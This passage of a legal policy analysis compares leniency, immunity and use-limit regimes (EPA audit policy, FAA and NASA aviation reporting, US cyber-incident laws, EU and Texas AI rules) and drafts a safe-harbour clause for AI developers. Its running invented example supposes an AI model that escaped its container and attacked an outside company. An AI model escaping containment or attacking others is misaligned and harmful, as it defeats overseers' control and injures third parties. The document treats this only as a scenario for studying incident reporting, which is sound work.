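- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and had no wider pattern of violations.
- The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an existing order or agreement.
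- The company cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first, for example because an employee noticed the problem by chance, gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part. In either case, the EPA can still recover the economic gain. If a factory saved $200,000 by installing a filter two years late, it may have to pay that sum, since it would otherwise have an advantage over competitors that complied on time.

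The 21 days start when anyone who works for the company has good reason to think that a violation may have occurred. A company can therefore miss the deadline if an engineer does not tell its lawyers about a possible violation. The fourth condition generally rules out disclosures made after an inspection or investigation has begun.

The EPA also does not normally recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies. But it can recommend charges against individual managers and employees, and the Justice Department decides for itself whom to prosecute. The policy is guidance, not a statute, and does not stop private citizens from suing over the pollution.

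EHS Daily Advisor reports that nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and that the EPA used the exception for serious harm to refuse relief fewer than a dozen times. One of those cases involved an employee's death, and another involved a release that forced nearby residents to evacuate.

The EPA's Audit Policy is still in use. ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* notes that the agency's recent "Compliance First" approach to enforcement emphasises the policy.

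### Which companies disclose, and whether they improve

The legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel studied the audit policy in several papers. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they analysed a dataset of disclosures and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for those violations. A promise of leniency therefore seems to work better when companies also expect regulators to look for violations.

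*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had disclosed their own violations with similar ones that had not. Regulators afterwards directed less of their enforcement effort at the disclosers. The disclosers' compliance and environmental performance improved, so the lighter treatment appears to have been justified. It would have been a mistake if companies had been confessing to small violations to distract regulators from large ones. The comparison cannot rule out that some companies had already decided to improve and disclosed as part of that effort.

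*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) is less favourable to voluntary schemes. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to keep them, while those with poor compliance records and those that had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely. Enforcement pressure can thus increase disclosures without improving behaviour to the same degree, and the companies that most need to change may gain least from a safe harbour.

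The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of their importance. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations companies had disclosed under the policy with violations the EPA had found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned reporting failures than emissions.

### Should a company's audit stay secret?

In the early 1990s the brewing company Coors studied air pollution from its Colorado operations. It found much higher emissions than regulators had assumed, told the state, and faced a penalty of about $1 million. The case became a standard example in arguments for protecting self-audits by law. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, Colorado followed in 1994, and many other states did the same.

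These laws offer two kinds of protection. An audit privilege keeps the audit report out of legal proceedings, and immunity removes the penalty for violations that the company discloses. Texas grants both protections. Its immunity covers administrative and civil penalties under any state environmental, health or safety requirement, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*.

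Supporters of the privilege argue that a candid audit gives prosecutors and private plaintiffs a ready-made case. A company that fears this may avoid auditing, or tell its auditors to put nothing in writing. The EPA objects that secrecy undermines public trust in self-policing, and that a company could use the privilege to hide evidence of serious pollution. Courts would also have to spend time deciding which documents count as part of an audit.

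The EPA had considerable leverage in this dispute because states need its approval to run many federal environmental programmes, and approval depends on adequate enforcement powers. Texas narrowed its law in 1997 under pressure from the EPA. State privileges also do not bind federal courts in cases under federal law. In *United States v. Dexter Corp.* (1990), a federal court refused to recognise a privilege for self-audits when the government sued under the Clean Water Act.

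As its own compromise, the EPA does not routinely request audit reports, but may seek them if it has independent reason to suspect a violation. It has not gone beyond this position. K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) notes that the "Compliance First" memo did not create an audit privilege.

Short and Toffel's finding that immunity encouraged disclosure only partly supports the laws. It suggests that companies respond to relief from penalties, but not that they also need secrecy. A government that wants to learn about violations has good reason to offer immunity first, since a privilege can leave it with less information than before.

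### Protection for airline staff who report mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, offers airline and repair-station employees immunity for many honest mistakes. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a company can agree with the agency to set up a reporting scheme in which a committee reviews each report. The committee has one member from management, one from the employee group or union, and one from the FAA.

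If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who submitted it. The employee may have to complete retraining or other corrective action, and loses the protection if they do not. The committee's members try to reach a consensus, but if they disagree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides.

The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, with a narrow exception for pilots who break a rule in an emergency. It must also exclude reports that appear to involve criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls "the Big Five".

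Deadlines used to be stricter. AIN's *FAA Working More Flexible ASAP Guidance* (2017) reported that the FAA was still pushing for reports within 24 hours but planned to loosen the programme's rules. Under the 2020 rules, the committee decides whether accepting a late report would be in the interest of safety. Lateness does not count against a report if the FAA has no other evidence of the event. A strict deadline would make little sense in that case, because the employee could stay silent.

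How the FAA may use an excluded report depends on why the committee excluded it. If the report involves the Big Five, the agency may use all of it as evidence and pass it to the police. If the committee excludes it for another reason, such as recklessness, the FAA may use only basic knowledge of the event, including the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, to start an independent investigation. It may not take any other evidence from the report. This restriction resembles the EU's *Dow Benelux* rule, under which a chance find can serve as a lead but not as proof.

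The programme does not give the employer the same immunity. A company can disclose its own violations under a separate FAA programme, and the agency can accept the disclosure even if it has already learned of the violation from an employee's report. Without this rule, a company could lose protection because an employee had reported first, which would give managers a reason to discourage reports.

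The FAA says much of the safety data from its reporting programme would otherwise be unobtainable. This is plausible, because staff can report mistakes that nobody else saw. However, the FAA runs the programme, and its statement is an opinion rather than a measurement of accidents prevented.

### NASA as an intermediary

Some people will not report to a regulator, no matter what it promises. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975, and by mid-August it had agreed to let NASA receive and analyse the reports. The FAA had concluded that people would report more freely to an organisation that could keep them anonymous, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

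Anyone who uses the airspace can report a hazard or mistake to NASA. NASA staff remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name without keeping a copy. The FAA sees only the anonymous information and may not use it, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. For pilots, this ban is in a federal regulation as well as in guidance.

However, NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with names attached. Crime reports go to the FAA and the Justice Department, and accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board.

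The FAA may still learn of the same event elsewhere, for instance from an air traffic controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found another violation by the pilot in the past five years
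- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The finding of a violation stays on record, so a pilot who avoids a penalty this way normally cannot do so again for five years. The system combines separation, a limit on use and immunity from sanctions.

The FAA states that no reporter's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*. That volume suggests that aviation workers trust the system, but it does not show how much of the trust comes from NASA's independence and how much from the chance to avoid a penalty. Pilots have a strong reason to file whenever they fear that someone else noticed their mistake.

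The same approach would be harder to apply to an industry with only a few companies. A report of flying at the wrong altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a detailed account of an AI model attacking an outside company could identify the model's developer even without names.

A House bill from November 2026, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would separate the investigation of cyber incidents from enforcement. It would set up a board to investigate major incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate or enforce anything, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. But the board would be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which will also enforce the 2022 reporting law, so the separation would be less complete than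 that between NASA and the FAA.

### Limits on using cybersecurity reports

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and each other about cyberattacks and ways to stop them. Its protections cover "cyber threat indicators", such as the method an attacker used or the flaw it exploited, and "defensive measures". A company that shares these properly is immune from lawsuits for doing so.

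The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including by bringing an enforcement action. Regulators may, however, use it to help write cybersecurity rules.

Because the limit covers only "lawful" activities, a regulator could argue that it did not apply if a company's indicator revealed that the company had broken a security rule. The Act also protects technical information about threats, but not a company's records of who approved a risky test or why nobody stopped it.

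The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. In February, Congress made one extension retroactive to the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Industry groups want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A longer renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

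Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse in the law's protection seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may share mainly because they benefit from each other's warnings. But the lapse was short, and many probably expected Congress to renew the law, so it shows little about what would happen if the protection ended permanently.

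The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. This duty has not yet taken effect because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has not issued its final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

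The Act contains three main protections for those who report. Under the provisions in the U.S. Code:

- Regulators may not use information obtained solely through a report to take enforcement action against the company.
- Nobody may use the report, or documents created only to prepare it, as evidence in court or before a regulator.
- Nobody may sue a company merely for submitting a required report.

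The first protection does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its reporting duty by reporting to the cybersecurity agency. A company that files one report to satisfy both duties may therefore lose the limit on how that report can be used.

The second protection covers the report but not the facts behind it. A server log that existed before the company started writing the report was not created only for it, so a regulator with the necessary powers can demand the log. The word "solely" similarly lets the regulator act on the same facts if it learns them from a customer or a journalist.

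If a company fails to report, the agency can request the information and then issue a subpoena. Answers to the request get the same protection as a report, but if the agency has to use a subpoena, it may pass what it learns to the attorney general or a regulator, who can use it for a prosecution or an enforcement action. A company that failed to report therefore still has a reason to answer the request.

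### Who may join a chemical weapons inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors check that factories are not making them. American chemical companies worried that inspections would expose trade secrets and unrelated violations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 addresses both concerns.

US officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, and must tell the judge what it knows about why inspectors chose the site. A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a breach, requires a criminal search warrant. A company that wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

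The Act also controls which American officials accompany the international team. It bars anyone from the EPA or OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, whose staff would be most likely to notice an illegal chemical drain or an unguarded machine. But a special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) must accompany every visit, so the Act does not exclude law enforcement in general.

The inspection's scope is also narrow. Inspectors may not examine research data, prices, personnel data, or records, such as accident files, that a company keeps to comply with environmental and workplace-safety rules, unless the Convention requires it.

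But the separation does not cover all information. The Act protects confidential business information from public disclosure, but provides for officials to share it with other federal agencies to enforce any law. An environmental regulator could therefore receive information from an inspection that its own staff were not allowed to attend. A statute that aims to keep inspections separate from enforcement needs to restrict how agencies share inspection information as well as who may attend.

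### The invented example under the four designs

The developer in the invented example would not qualify for a reduced penalty under the EPA's model, because it never disclosed the incident and an inspection was already under way when the regulator's staff read the logs. The EPA would probably not treat access through employee accounts as disclosure of every file those accounts could open, because a company has to tell the agency about a specific violation. Even an early disclosure might not have qualified if the developer had discovered the incident through legally required monitoring.

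Immunity like the FAA's could have protected an engineer who reported the model's escape, unless the engineer had acted recklessly or intentionally broken a rule. The developer would have needed to use a separate programme for companies. Neither scheme would have protected the engineer or the developer if nobody had made a report.

A limit on use might protect the developer from the fine, depending on how Congress wrote it. A rule like the one in the 2022 law would not, because the logs existed before any report and the developer filed none. A rule that barred regulators from using anything they learned during an evaluation to impose a fine would block this fine. It would also protect a developer that had deliberately hidden an incident, unless it excluded concealment, as the aviation programmes exclude intentional violations.

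Under a separation rule like the one in the chemical weapons law, staff who enforce the reporting duty could not have joined the evaluation. The evaluators might still have read the logs, but they could not have imposed the fine themselves. If the law had also forbidden them to pass on the logs, the enforcement staff would have had to learn of the incident another way. A sensible exception would let evaluators warn other officials about an immediate danger, as NASA does when it quickly passes on urgent safety information without the reporter's name.

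## Safe harbours for AI developers

Pilots and factory owners can often work out in advance what they would gain by reporting a mistake, but frontier AI developers usually can't. The protections in AI laws and bills mostly reward testing, documentation or following official guidance. Hardly any promise a fixed benefit to a developer that reports an incident it could have kept quiet. Some protections limit fines paid to the state, and others limit damages claims by people harmed by an AI product.

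| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox rule, Article 57(12) | Law | Fines under the AI Act |
| EU credit for code of practice commitments, Article 101 | Law | The size of a fine |
| Texas cure period and self-discovery defence | Law since January 2026 | State civil penalties |
| California's SB 813 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Nothing directly, but courts may consider an audit |
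| RISE Act | Bill in a Senate committee | Damages claims over professional use |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Claims against IVOs, not developers |

### European sandboxes and the code of practice

An AI regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the AI Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, methods and timeframe. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if the participant keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant must still compensate anyone it harms.

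This rule will rarely help a frontier developer with its models, because sandboxes are for AI systems and the national authorities that normally run them do not enforce the rules on models. A developer might argue that the ban on fines covers any breach of the Act. The Commission would reply that a company cannot have followed an authority's guidance on duties which that authority had no power to supervise.

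The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must take these commitments into account when it sets a fine, but the article does not specify a discount. In guidelines from the same month, the Commission said that following the code may reduce a fine, and that it would focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, can expect more questions about how they comply.

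The AI Office also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and help them to comply. That promise ran until 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so it probably saved signatories little money. If the Commission tried to penalise a shortfall from that first year, a signatory could still rely on the EU principle of legitimate expectations, which can hold an authority to a precise assurance.

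A developer that hid a serious incident would gain little from these safe harbours. Signatories to the code commit to reporting serious incidents, so the developer would be asking for credit for a commitment it had broken.

### Texas: time to cure and a defence for self-discovery

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system meant to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The state attorney general enforces it, but must notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, changes its internal policies to prevent another, and sends a written statement with supporting documents.

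A court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company does not cure, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The cure period gives companies little reason to report their own violations, because they can wait for the attorney general's letter, fix the problem and pay nothing.

A separate defence protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, through feedback from someone who believed there was one, or by following state guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The statute mentions the NIST framework only in connection with internal review, although the law firm Baker Botts lists compliance with it as a safe harbour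 in its own right.

The Texas defence does not require a company to tell the attorney general what it found, or even to end the violation, whereas the EPA's audit policy requires companies to disclose violations and end them. Read literally, the Texas defence would protect a company whose testers found a violation in March and whose managers let it continue until December. A court might reject that reading, because the Act requires judges to interpret it in line with its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks.

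The developer in the invented example would not need the defence, because the Act does not require incident reports. The Act also bars penalties for an AI system that "has not been deployed", but does not specify whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. Texas has a sandbox too, but Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* notes that the Act's core prohibitions still apply to participants. Enforcement may change in 2027, since Democrats won the attorney general's office in November, as Lau and colleagues report.

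### California's abandoned liability shield

California considered a much stronger protection and dropped it. The first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been a complete defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The defence would have covered both the developer and any company that used the product carelessly.

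In April 2025 McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but a victim could have overturned this with contrary evidence. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions of the bill dropped the presumption too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show a jury a favourable audit, and the victim can answer that the auditor missed the fault or used a poor standard.

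The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the California law as a voluntary framework. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations, as does the FRONTIER Act. No developer in California has to hire one. The law does not reduce fines or protect a company that reports an incident.

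### Two federal bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from damages claims when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. Under the text of the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune for the product's errors if it met three conditions:

- It publishes a model card, a technical description of the product's training data, performance and limitations.
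- It publishes the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. It may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must give written reasons.
- It tells professionals about the product's known failures and the uses it is suited to.

The immunity in Sen. Cynthia Lummis' AI bill would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill does not create "blanket immunity", because developers must disclose information to qualify.

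The RISE Act would give developers a direct reason to admit faults. A developer that discovers a material new way its product fails would have 30 days to update its published documents. If it did not, and the omission caused harm after the deadline, it would lose its immunity for that harm. But where the immunity applies, a patient harmed by an error in an AI diagnosis might be able to sue only the doctor, who may have had no practical way to spot the error.

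PolicySoup's tracker, *RISE Act of 2025*, lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the other pending federal bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The FRONTIER Act would shield IVOs from most lawsuits but would give developers no general safe harbour. The U.S. House text gives them two narrow protections. A developer would not be liable for an inaccurate statement in its public report on a model if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the danger before issuing an emergency order against a model.

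Neither protection would reduce a fine for failing to report an incident. A developer could report confidentially, and only officials who needed the information could read the report. But the bill would not stop those officials from using it to seek a penalty, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive it.

### Who gains and who loses

The case for protection is that developers will report problems earlier, and show inspectors more, if doing so carries less legal risk. Brundage and colleagues point to regimes that reward self-disclosure. Research on the EPA's audit policy gives this argument limited support.

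A group of academics and civil-society experts supported SB 813, writing that the original bill would encourage companies to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, also backed the version with the full defence. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that Fathom hoped at the time to become one of the certifying bodies.

The committee feared that developers would in effect buy immunity. Certifying bodies would compete for clients and might lower their standards to attract them. Certification could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a firm that used a certified product would be liable only for intentional misconduct and so would be safer not knowing about the product's dangers.

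Critics on both sides doubted the standards. The committee thought developers would do just enough to stay certified. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care". The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers not to decide too early who should certify that a company is making a good-faith effort.

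Victims would have borne the losses from a bad certificate. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars but uses it anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that victims should not lose their rights because a standard is poor. The final law is close to that position.

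These objections apply mainly to immunity from damages claims. If a regulator waives a fine, an injured person can still sue, and no private body has sold the waiver. A legislature that wants earlier disclosure can therefore reduce fines without limiting damages claims.

Developers might say that they fear lawsuits more than fines, and that a candid report gives plaintiffs evidence. A rule like the one in the 2022 law on cyber incidents, which keeps only the report out of court, would ease part of that worry without taking away anyone's right to sue.

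### When disclosure pays

A simple calculation shows how large a discount on a fine needs to be. Let *F* be the fine, *d* the discount for disclosure, *c* the extra cost of disclosing, such as legal advice and lost business, and *p* the chance that the regulator finds out anyway. A developer that discloses pays *F*(1 − *d*) + *c*. One that stays silent faces an expected fine of *pF*. Disclosure pays when

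*F*(1 − *d*) + *c* < *pF*, which is the same as *p* > (1 − *d*) + *c*/*F*.

If a developer faces a fine of $3 million, the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois, and disclosure earns a 75% discount but adds $0.5 million in other costs, disclosing costs $1.25 million. That is cheaper on average than staying silent only if the chance of detection is above about 42%. With a full waiver, disclosure costs $0.5 million and the threshold falls to about 17%. With no discount, disclosure costs $3.5 million, more than the fine, so silence is cheaper even if the regulator is certain to find out.

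The next table gives the chance of detection above which disclosure pays, with the extra cost held at $0.5 million.

| Fine | 50% discount | 75% discount | Full waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Never pays | 75% | 50% |
| $3 million | 67% | 42% | 17% |
| $100 million | 50.5% | 25.5% | 0.5% |

When fines are small, even a generous discount may not outweigh the drawbacks of disclosing a violation. In Texas, by contrast, a company that cures its violation after the attorney general's letter pays no fine, so it has nothing to gain by disclosing earlier.

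Inspectors with wider access are more likely to detect hidden incidents. Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of finding an incident if the developer provides only an interface for testing the model, and a 60% chance if it provides employee accounts. If the fine is $3 million, the expected fine for staying silent is $0.6 million with narrow access and $1.8 million with wide access. Suppose also that disclosure earns a 75% discount on the fine but brings $0.5 million in other costs, for a total of $1.25 million. Disclosure is then cheaper than silence if the law requires wide access. But if the developer can choose, its cheapest option is to provide narrow access and stay silent, unless the discount exceeds about 97%.

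A higher fine for unreported incidents also lowers the threshold. If the fine doubles to $6 million when the regulator finds such an incident, and the 75% discount still applies to the original $3 million, the threshold falls from 42% to about 21%.

The model simplifies by treating the developer as a single decision-maker that knows the odds and cares only about average cost. A manager who fears dismissal may hide an incident even when disclosure would be cheaper for the company, while an engineer may leak it. Disclosure can also cost far more than $0.5 million if customers leave, victims sue or a government suspends the AI model. Reporting one incident may also draw attention to others.

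The model also assumes that the developer already knows about the violation, so it cannot show whether leniency makes companies search harder for problems. It leaves out the harm to other people while a company stays silent. Leniency may weaken prevention too. With a full waiver, a developer that discloses a violation pays $0.5 million instead of up to $3 million, so it has less reason to spend money on avoiding violations.

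### A clause for the invented example

The draft clause below assumes one addition to the law in the invented example. When the regulator gives notice of an evaluation, the developer has ten working days to list every incident in which any of its models, released or not, acted outside its container.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer reports the incident in writing, naming the model and the date, before the regulator learns of it from another source. Giving access to accounts or files is not a report. |
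| Deadline | The regulator waives the fine if it receives the report within 21 days of when the developer's safety staff had good reason to believe the incident had happened. It reduces the fine by 75% if the report comes later, but no more than ten working days after the next notice of an evaluation. |
| Scope | The relief covers fines for violations that led to the incident and for reporting it late, whether or not the developer has released the model. It does not affect damages claims or orders to make a model safe. |
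| Use limit | No authority may rely on information from an evaluation to fine the developer for a violation outside the evaluation's stated subject. Authorities may use the information to stop a present danger or to prove that the developer's list was knowingly false. |
| Derivative evidence | The use limit also covers evidence that an authority found because of that information. It does not cover evidence that the authority can show it obtained independently. |
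| Exclusions | The developer gets no relief if it caused the incident intentionally or recklessly, if the incident killed or seriously injured someone, or if it had a closely related violation in the past three years. |
| Duty to repair | The developer contains the danger at once, preserves the logs, and corrects the cause within 60 days or by a later date that the regulator approves. |
| Loss of protection | The developer loses the relief if it fails to make the repair or destroys records. If it knowingly misleads the regulator, it also loses the use limit. It may contest either loss before a judge before it has to pay. |

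Under the safe harbour's trigger, giving the regulator access to logs does not in itself count as disclosing an incident. Otherwise, a developer could leave an incident among millions of log entries and later say that it had told the regulator. The 21-day deadline for disclosure, the 60-day deadline for correction and the three-year rule on repeat violations come from the EPA's audit policy.

The later deadline relies on an evaluation making detection more likely. A developer that expected in January to keep its secret may change its mind in June, when it learns that officials will have employee accounts. A 75% discount may then be enough to make it disclose. A full waiver at that stage would tempt developers to stay silent until an evaluation was coming.

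The exclusion for intentional conduct applies to conduct that caused the incident, not to the developer's earlier failure to report it. If the exclusion also covered deliberate concealment, a developer that had hidden an incident would gain nothing by coming forward.

Without the list of incidents, the use limit would reward developers for staying silent about incidents, because the regulator could not fine them for anything its staff happened to read about another model. With the list, the logs can lead to such a fine only if the developer lied. An honest developer therefore loses nothing by giving wider access, but the law should also set a minimum level of access for everyone, because a dishonest developer would still prefer to give less. In the EU, the list should contain only facts, because of *Orkem*.

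The clause cannot override constitutional rules. If inspectors in the United States violate the Fourth Amendment by reading the logs, a court might refuse to admit the logs even as proof that the list was false.

Suppose the fine in the example is $3 million. If the developer had listed the incident in time, it would pay $750,000 plus the cost of disclosing. If it had knowingly left the incident out, the regulator could use the logs and seek the full fine. If the people who prepared the list honestly did not know about the incident, the use limit would still apply and the regulator could not use the logs to support a fine.

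In the original version of the example, nobody asked the developer for a list, so the fine would fail. The regulator could not make the fine valid by requesting the incident file that its staff had read about in the logs. It could still fine the developer if the company that the model attacked had independently reported the incident.
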